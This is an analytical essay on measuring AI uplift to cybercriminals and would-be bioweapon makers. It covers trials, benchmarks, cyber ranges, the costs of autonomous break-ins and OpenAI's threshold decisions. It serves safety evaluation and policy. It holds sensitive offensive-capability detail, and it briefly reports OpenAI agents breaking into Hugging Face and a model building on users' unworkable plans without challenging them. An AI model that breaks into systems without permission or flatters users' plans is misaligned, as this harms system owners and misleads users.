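Defenders also have AI, and their gains reduce expected harm by lowering each attempt's chance of success. If AI raises the crew's output 3.6 times, defenders can cancel that gain by making each attempt 72% less likely to succeed. Published models mostly leave this out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets defenders' gains to zero, which makes its estimate of harm an upper bound, and treats a matching model of defence as necessary further work. Murray and colleagues also omit defenders' gains, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster.

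Even if defenders gain on average, the crew's victims could lose. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that large firms and rich countries do most of the spending on security, while small businesses, hospitals and poorly funded public bodies may benefit less. Their estimate of total damage also includes about $100 billion a year for prevention, so if criminals' progress leads a company to buy more security, that spending counts as harm even when it prevents an attack.

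### From reported losses to severe harm

The FBI publishes the most widely used official count of cybercrime losses. Victims reported $20.877 billion for 2025, up 26% from 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If that means at least $200 billion of added damage, reported losses would have to grow to 10.6 times their 2025 level. They would have to grow to 5.8 times that level for an added $100 billion, the marker that Lukosiute and her co-authors use.

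Speeding up most of a criminal's work can raise losses only so far, because the rest still takes as long as before. If AI instantly did 80% of every criminal's work and the number of criminals stayed the same, losses could rise at most fivefold.

The FBI's total greatly understates worldwide losses. It covers only incidents that victims submit, and most of those victims live in the United States (CyberScoop, 2026). Lukosiute and colleagues multiply the 2024 figure by ten, assuming that victims report only a tenth of losses, and then by 3.8 to scale from the American economy to the world economy. They also test the opposite extreme, in which victims report 90% of losses. The table applies both corrections to the 2025 figure and includes the researchers' central estimate.

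| Baseline | Yearly losses | Growth needed to add $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | $21 billion | to 10.6 times |
| The same scaled to the world, if victims report 90% | $88 billion | to 3.3 times |
| Central estimate of Lukosiute and colleagues | $500 billion | to 1.4 times |
| FBI losses scaled to the world, if victims report 10% | $790 billion | to 1.25 times |

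So the growth that counts as severe ranges from a quarter to more than tenfold, depending on the baseline. The $500 billion figure is the most careful of the four, but still rough. It combines a UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, an academic survey of about 10,000 American adults from 2020 and estimates of global security spending. To get from the British survey to a world total, Lukosiute and her co-authors guessed that a company's yearly losses are three times those from its worst incident, and then scaled up by GDP. Their 90% interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

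On their central estimate, AI could add $200 billion in damage without helping everyone. The total would rise by 40% if crews responsible for 16% of the damage each got the 3.6-fold speed-up. Lukosiute and her co-authors similarly argue that a 20% rise would reach the $100 billion marker, and that efficiency gains in existing methods could plausibly produce that rise without any new ability. Their arithmetic is right, but an efficiency gain raises losses only if it eases a bottleneck, and the estimate can't show whether it would.

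The estimate also depends on which crimes are counted. Fraud makes up 85% of the FBI's total, leaving only about $3.2 billion from other crimes. Victims reported just $32.3 million in ransomware losses. Security Point Break (2026) describes this figure as understated because many victims leave out downtime and repairs. The ten groups in the SaferAI example would alone cost their victims three times that amount. If only break-ins were counted, losses would therefore have to grow far more than tenfold to reach severe harm. Lukosiute and her co-authors count fraud because much of it relies on data stolen in break-ins.

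Even if AI did add $200 billion, it might be impossible to show, because a 40% increase fits easily inside an interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 26% rise in the FBI's figures could come from AI, other changes in crime, or more victims filing reports. Lukosiute and her co-authors suggest that a standing panel of experts track other signs for each type of crime, such as talk of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in hiring by fraud gangs.

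### Who official forecasters expect to gain

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, forecast in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC again forecast more frequent and more intense attacks, resulting more from improvements to existing methods than from new ones. Of the four factors, these changes would mainly increase the number of attempts and their chance of success.

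The NCSC expects attackers to gain unequally from AI. Until 2027, only highly capable state groups would have the money, data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations. Skilled criminals would use automation to work at larger scale and would sell AI tools as a service. Novices would gain through those tools, but "from a low base", and mostly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise reported that test attacks on AI projects showed lower barriers for criminals and fraudsters, and described criminals selling AI-equipped toolkits as services.

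If novices get their help from skilled toolmakers, novice uplift and operational scaling are linked. A model that lets a toolmaker serve many more customers also gives those customers new abilities, though a student volunteer using the model directly might gain nothing. Yet most developers' cyber thresholds focus on low-skilled users, and the Frontier Model Forum observes that they generally don't address highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm.

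The NCSC bases its judgements on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and published research. It expresses them in fixed phrases such as "highly likely", each of which stands for a range of probabilities. These phrases describe how sure the analysts are that attacks will increase, but not by how much, so a developer can't use them to tell a 5% increase from a fivefold one.

The NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI then confirmed that Astra could attack many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The forecast no longer holds for the technology, but it may still hold for criminal attackers, because these AI systems were a developer's.

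### What the quantitative models estimate

To supply the missing numbers, Murray and colleagues first estimated the four factors without AI, using incident reports and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for the ransomware scenario, discussed their reasons and answered again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model to play five different experts.

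With the best AI of autumn 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of nine scenarios, most of all for amateur fraud against small and medium-sized organisations. Otherwise, Murray and colleagues found no clear relation between attackers' skill and how much they gained from AI, which gives little support to the idea that AI mainly helps novices or mainly helps experts. Estimated harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to the way the simulated experts stated their uncertainty, so these falls are weak evidence that AI hinders anyone.

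Attempts per actor were not the largest source of change in any scenario. In the small-company ransomware case, the simulated experts' most likely value rose from 200 attacks per group to about 215 with the AI of 2025, and to about 250 with a model that could solve every task in both tests. By the speed-up formula, a tool that did a fifth of the work instantly would produce the same 25% rise. The simulated experts explained that more attacks would attract more police attention and require infrastructure that the groups lack. A model's ability to hack doesn't remove these bottlenecks. The number of groups rose proportionally more, from 10 to about 12 and then 18.

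This is the best published argument against treating the scaling criterion as the obvious choice for cybersecurity, but it rests on a language model's estimates. For the one scenario that both the model and human experts judged, the experts expected a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases more than ten times larger. The model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attacks were up to 70% lower. The human estimates also have problems. Only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, and one of them gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it.

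AI may also reach perfect scores on the tests sooner than the experts expected. Forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench in 2025 by 20 percentage points, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Faster progress wouldn't change what a perfect score would mean for crime, but the higher set of estimates would apply sooner.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats the extra attacks that AI makes possible as a fraction of existing ones, but acknowledges that this may be too conservative for systems that run autonomously at machine speed. If a model needs no operator, the number of attacks would depend more on the AI's abilities than on the number of criminals. "Actors" and "attempts per actor" would no longer be separate factors, and counting novices or a crew's working hours would be of little use to an evaluator.

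Murray and colleagues would ideally replace expert judgement with controlled studies that compare how often attackers succeed with and without AI. Such studies are expensive, can cover only existing models, and are not feasible for some attackers, such as state agencies spying on well-defended targets.

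## Controlled trials of novices and experts working with AI

Researchers have now run several controlled studies of the kind that Murray and colleagues wanted, mostly in biology. The volunteers work on tasks that stand in for parts of an attack.

Researchers give all participants the same task, randomly assign them to work with AI or with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and score everyone in the same way, by success, quality or time. Random assignment should put talented people in both groups, so the difference in average scores estimates the model's uplift over the ordinary tools. In small trials, though, most of the talented people can still end up in one group by chance. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. A wide interval that includes zero means the trial was inconclusive, but readers often mistake it for a finding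 that AI doesn't help.

Most of these trials measure success rates or time per task. Hardly any count completed operations, which is what the operational-scaling criterion needs.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, run by the research organisation Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial recruited 153 volunteers, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had access to the internet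 with AI tools blocked.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about equally compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, far higher than they observed. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is still evidence against very large effects. In an analysis chosen after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

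AI users did get further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A longer trial might have turned that lead into completed sequences, or chatbots may be least useful for the last steps. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

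The UK government made a stronger claim in December 2025. Its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says AI has helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously out of their reach. Active Site's trial gives that claim limited support. The clearest gain was in growing cells, which 69% of AI users managed, compared with 55% of the internet group.

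The completion rates don't estimate how often a novice would succeed outside the trial. Volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they did the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks into one project, and the trial can't show whether AI would help with that.

### Beginners at a screen

Novices gained much more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked through eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, some with several AI models and some with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with AI, roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of a 4.16-fold gain (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy rates.

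The study randomly assigned only 47 of its 57 participants to work with or without AI. These 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each worked in one condition throughout. The other ten had no science background and switched between AI and no AI from task to task in a fixed order.

On three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted, novices with AI scored higher than the experts. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, so the result does not show outright that the novice-uplift criterion has been met. Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, experts 33% and novices with AI 25%. The trial therefore largely measured how well novices pass on a model's answers, which would explain why the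 gains were so much larger than in the laboratory, where people had to do the work by hand.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem. The researchers suspect this was because they had given every participant the key published paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. The result is also hard to interpret because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

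*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares these two trials, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also suggests that people with some university biology could gain more than complete novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues raise the same possibility, but prior experience didn't clearly change the benefit of AI in their trial, which included very few people with much experience.

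In an earlier Anthropic trial, participants planned the acquisition of biological weapons but did no laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports, without a statistical test, that participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. According to Zhang and colleagues, the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Opus 4. They also criticise earlier trials of this kind for having as few as eight to ten participants. In groups that small, two or three unusually good or bad plans could account for much of the gap between the two models. Anthropic's 2025 laboratory trial, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift.

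These trials compare AI with the internet. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead reports a small novice trial with a moving baseline, comparing the company's open model Beam with another open model, Kimi K3. The result was inconclusive, and even a clear result would have shown only what Beam adds for someone who already has Kimi K3.

### Biologists with doctorates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, describes a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no weapons background, rather than with novices. They had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult piece of virology that other scientists had published. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make it fail.

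The twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. Ten who used the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic had said in advance that it would treat an average below 1.8 as notable. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical errors. Five attempts by the model without a biologist averaged 4.0, so the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone.

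In an earlier trial with the older Opus 4.5, biologists averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using its successor. They had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. Either the extra day helped or groups of about ten are too small to rank successive generations of a model. Both explanations make it harder for a developer to use such a trial to decide whether its newest model has crossed a capability threshold.

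In a second trial, ten biologists with access to Mythos Preview wrote plans for a catastrophic biological event. The graders found no plan that both drew heavily on the model and was likely to work. They also noted that the model sometimes built on a user's unworkable idea without challenging it. The trial had no control group without AI, so it relied on the graders' judgment of how much the model had contributed.

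Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to probe the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which Anthropic defines partly as saving an expert meaningful time. Anthropic counts a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model has reached its lower threshold, for people with basic training. It thus uses time saved for experts as evidence about what novices could do. This is reasonable if information that saves an expert time would also fill gaps in a novice's knowledge, but Active Site's volunteers had plenty of information and most still failed.

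Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading of its upper threshold, which covers novel weapons, many models already gave "significant help" because they made people more productive in general. It said this was not the risk it had in mind and that it was uncertain how much a model might accelerate people who already had the expertise. The two trials couldn't reduce that uncertainty because they graded what biologists with no weapons background could write in 16 hours. An expert who can already do the work would benefit differently, perhaps by finishing a project in one year instead of two.

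### Few trials of attackers

Cybersecurity has much less evidence from human participants. The main randomised trial, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people three practice attacks to carry out from start to finish. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers divided participants into novices and people with a technical background, some of whom knew cybersecurity.

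Most differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the opening questions, and the researchers think the models gave them a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. This fits the laboratory trial, in which AI users got further but did not finish more often.

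Novices who completed a challenge with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those who completed it without, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, although neither result was statistically significant. These ratios also compare only people who finished, and randomly assigning AI doesn't ensure that the finishers in each group are comparable, even in a larger sample. If AI helps slower people finish, their times lower the AI group's average speed and hide some of the benefit.

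In RAND's trial, the models refused at least one request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. RAND therefore measured models together with their safeguards, whereas Active Site and Anthropic removed some or all of the safeguards from their models. A trial with safeguards that slow people down may understate the capability that a threshold is meant to identify.

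A few smaller studies add little to this. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) focuses on one main participant. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers 41 contest participants, of whom the researchers classed three as experts. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a planned controlled study of developers repairing software flaws with and without AI.

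Contests have more participants than controlled trials but don't assign them to groups at random. In NeuroGrid, a three-day event on the training platform Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others, and that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) compares the number of tasks completed at the same event and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the others overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams.

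The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely, but the choice of measure matters a lot. Novice uplift would appear as weak teams solving challenges they previously could not, and operational scaling as strong teams solving more challenges in three days. The fourfold gain among elite teams is the closest these studies come to measuring throughput. That gain may largely reflect which teams chose to enter with AI, since a team that has already built and tested an AI agent is probably more motivated than one that came to try a few puzzles.

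There is almost no randomised evidence on professional attackers. RAND's results slightly favour the view that novices gain more, but the participants were below expert level, and each attempted each challenge once. Some developers word their cyber thresholds around scaling, and no trial supports or refutes that choice.

### Does saved time reach the finished product?

Software companies are a better place to study skilled people because their work passes through several stages, many people do it every day, and the records are detailed. If AI speeds up the writing of code, researchers can check whether companies also finish more software. A threshold for operational scaling depends on the same thing, whether speeding up one stage of a skilled crew's work increases its total output.

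In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. METR's later estimates could not establish how large current gains are, according to the blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The study did not assign tools at random, and keen developers may adopt early, but the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic code completion to agents that work unsupervised.

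| Stage of work | Output with AI tools, relative to output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote seventeen times as much code and released 30% more software. The blog post cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes up 25% to 35% of the work. A tool that did that share instantly would raise output by 33% to 54% under the speed-up formula, so a 30% rise is about what we would expect if people still did nearly everything else.

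Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the material it receives from the stage before with human effort. They estimate that the two replace each other poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If both inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration, that elasticity gives

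output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the material from the earlier stage and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of *A* raises it by only 26%, because someone still has to review, choose and release. The crew with four hundred prepared targets and one person who can break in is in much the same position.

The gains shrank again after release. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the additional apps were poor or people had no more time for apps. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers concluded that AI's effect depends on whether it eases constraints later in the process.

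In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized firm that had ordered its engineers to double the number of changes they got into the product. By April 2026, the rate per developer had reached 2.09 times its earlier level. Review could easily have become a bottleneck, since the load on each reviewer also roughly doubled, but automated review overtook human review. The share of changes the firm accepted and the share it later undid both stayed steady.

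The study had no comparison group, and the firm had made the number of changes its target, so some engineers may have split their work into smaller pieces. The count also doesn't measure whether customers got a better product. Still, the two studies together suggest that the same kind of tool can produce anything from a modest gain to a doubling, depending on how an organisation arranges the rest of its work.

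It is unclear which of these a criminal group would resemble. Criminals don't need a colleague to approve their code, and a tool that works on half its targets may be good enough for them, so their gains could be larger than a software firm's. But they also need to find victims who will pay, move the money, and avoid getting caught, and the GitHub data has no close equivalent to any of these.

### One person, one task, an old model

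Attackers don't volunteer for trials, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible to recruit. It also warns that designing, approving and running a trial can take weeks to months. Active Site paid its volunteers by the hour and barred them from studying the tasks at home. A determined attacker would work evenings, choose whichever tools worked best and perhaps learn to use them far better than four hours of training allows.

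The models tested in a trial are also out of date by the time the results are published. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the AI Security Institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task a leading model can complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months. RAND began its trial in September 2025 and published the results on May 28, 2026. At that rate, the length of task the newest models could complete would have more than tripled between those dates.

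Four weeks later, RAND published a follow-up to its trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model work on a computer as an agent, running publicly available models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and very little supervision. No novices took part, so the test doesn't show how many beginners could do the same. But the researchers used no real cyber knowledge in their instructions, which makes the near-zero completion rates in the earlier trial less reassuring.

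A trial that finds no uplift is usually out of date as soon as a better model comes out, while a finding of uplift stays relevant longer because the next model will probably help at least as much. Developers can reasonably use an old positive result to justify safeguards on a new model, but they shouldn't use an old null result to conclude that a new model needs none.

Better trials would also have to measure different things. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly produce more successful attacks. Sperisen and colleagues want test systems with active defenders, because leading models now solve the undefended ones too easily. A trial of the operational-scaling criterion could combine both ideas. It would recruit teams of professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, randomly assign AI to some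 of them, and give every team a long queue of defended practice networks. After a month, the researchers would count the networks each team had broken into and examine how its members had spent their time. This would cost far more than a day with student volunteers, and it still wouldn't measure whether real victims would refuse to pay a ransom.

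## Tests of whether models remove bottlenecks in cyber operations

Developers mostly decide whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold by testing the model by itself, which is quicker and cheaper than running trials with volunteers. These tests have no control group, so they can't measure uplift directly. Depending on its design, a test can measure the hardest task the model can complete (peak skill), whether the model can carry out a whole operation without a person (end-to-end automation), or the cost of each completed operation. Automation and cost matter most for OpenAI's High level, which concerns limits on scale, but most published scores measure peak skill.

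### Puzzles and known flaws

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a small, isolated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on these exercises in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its own exercises by difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could complete one at the expert level. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at expert exercises 73% of the time.

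Evaluators often give a model many tries and count the best one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a rule that credits a model with solving an exercise if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. This kind of scoring can make a large difference in cost look like a moderate difference in skill. If every attempt costs $50, a model that succeeds one time in ten spends $500 per success on average, and a model that succeeds nine times in ten spends about $56. Under the best-of-twelve rule, the first would score about 72% and the second almost 100%.

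In an exploit benchmark, a model has to build a working exploit for a flaw in real software. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in one browser component and gives full credit for a single success in five attempts. For CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications, OpenAI instead ran three attempts at each of 34 flaws and reported how often a single attempt worked. It wanted to know how consistently a model could exploit flaws that its experts considered fairly straightforward. Reporting this success rate makes CVE-Bench more useful for judging scale, even though its tasks are easier.

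By spring 2026, AISI's short exercises were nearly too easy to measure the best models' abilities. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six tasks that would each take a human expert eight to twelve hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a tight cap on computing. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that without it, success rates would be too high to estimate the length of tasks the models can handle.

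### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers in which the model has to plan an attack, carry out each step and connect the steps. Of these tests, it comes closest to testing end-to-end automation. In The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a small, poorly defended company, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

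A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to finish, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Epoch AI attributes some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview's ability to the difference between its two versions, since the early one was very close to GPT-5.5. A developer that tests an early version and then keeps training could therefore release a model that crosses a threshold the tested version did not.

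On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

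The Zero Energy tests also gave a cost per completed break-in, which is rarely available. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, forty break-ins would cost $6,720, which a crew extorting money from forty companies a month could easily afford. If each run had its own network, all forty could take place on the same day.

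Real break-ins would be harder in several ways. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to an attack. AISI turned off one important security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But Zorz notes that AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could each improve the results.

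### The first model at High

Despite the 76% score in November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable but below its High threshold, and expected later models to cross it soon. It placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High too, because the model's performance wasn't consistent enough. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High.

OpenAI examined past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It tested the first with professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, the second with a set of 15 simulated networks, and the third with CVE-Bench. It set a "canary threshold" for each test, a score meant to give early warning. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all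 three thresholds.

The model did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the exercises, and on CVE-Bench it improved only from 87% to 90%. Its largest gain was on the simulated networks, where it passed 12 of the 15 scenarios and its predecessor passed 8. So the model reached High mostly because of better automation. This fits the scaling criterion, but a scenario counted as passed if even one of 16 trials succeeded, so a model with a one-in-sixteen chance per trial would pass about 64% of the time.

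The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI and was less impressed. *Irregular's Model Evaluation* reports that the model didn't finish any of the multi-stage attack scenarios, because it lost track or failed to adapt when an early assumption was wrong. Irregular found the model broadly similar to its two predecessors, and described the High classification as a "conservative deployment posture" that OpenAI's canary thresholds could trigger.

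OpenAI's system card describes the risk as sustained campaigns of espionage, disruption or large-scale financial harm, and treats opportunistic ransomware and phishing as conventional abuse. The crew that goes from four small extortions a month to forty would probably fall under conventional abuse. The wording of the High threshold covers a rise in volume, but OpenAI built its tests around campaigns quite different from the crew's work.

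### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model was capable enough, but it did not claim that the model had removed any bottleneck. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks. On the day of release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model "hits 'high'", which blurred the distinction between possible and demonstrated capability.

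The system card calls success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. A model that fails any of them is therefore below the threshold, but passing all three does not prove that a model has reached it. In practice, the threshold becomes the point at which OpenAI no longer has a good argument that the model falls short.

This approach is reasonable because safeguards take time to build and wrongly calling a dangerous model safe is probably the worse mistake. Test scores also tend to understate what a model can do. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process) on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money could expect better results than AISI got.

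But a threshold applied like this depends heavily on the developer's tests. Four of the 15 simulated networks were new in February, and GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four. Without them, it would have passed 73% instead of 53%. Harder scenarios keep a test informative, but they also make it easier for a developer to conclude that a model is below the threshold, and the developer chooses when to add them.

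Once models have mastered every test, the tests can no longer rule out that a new model has High capability. OpenAI had been planning since December 2025 as though each new model could be High. As a result, the label covers models with very different abilities. OpenAI treated both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol as High, although GPT-5.3-Codex finished none of Irregular's scenarios and Sol finished six of ten. Sol still failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

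OpenAI's method can also wrongly rule a model out. Suppose a model can do the routine break-ins that only the crew's fifth member could do before, but can't solve professional-level exercises. It would fail the test for advanced exploits, so OpenAI's method would place it below High, even though the crew would go from four victims to forty. The method rules models out safely only if removing any bottleneck that matters requires all three skills. OpenAI derived those skills from incidents of severe harm, which leaves out large amounts of ordinary crime.

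### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI applied the same standard to Astra at the Critical level. This time it went on to collect more evidence, and on September 1 it found that the model did meet the threshold. It couldn't use its capture-the-flag set or CVE-Bench for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company had retired both because models had become too good at them.

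Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different published flaw it remembered. OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this set, Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used fewer tokens. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a technology company's blog post, puts Astra's score on the new set at 39%. During this test, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

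OpenAI's own experts then tested Astra against current, well-protected software. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research, and it could split the work among up to 64 copies of itself. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser build that the experts found lacked some of the public version's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra took no more than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

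This is strong evidence of Astra's peak capability and of its ability to automate one difficult stage of an attack. It is less clear whether Astra meets the threshold, which requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI describes successes against a browser and an operating system but doesn't say how many targets Astra failed to break.

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports zero-days in widely used databases, a browser component and a mobile device, but no success against a fully hardened target. Irregular had also disabled one of the browser's main protections. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular had graded the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions weren't very good, since Astra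 solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and 30% of the "Medium" ones.

OpenAI and Irregular agree that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in real products. The Critical finding depends largely on how strictly one reads "hardened". The strict reading would have been a surprising choice for OpenAI, given what its experts had just seen the model do to a browser.

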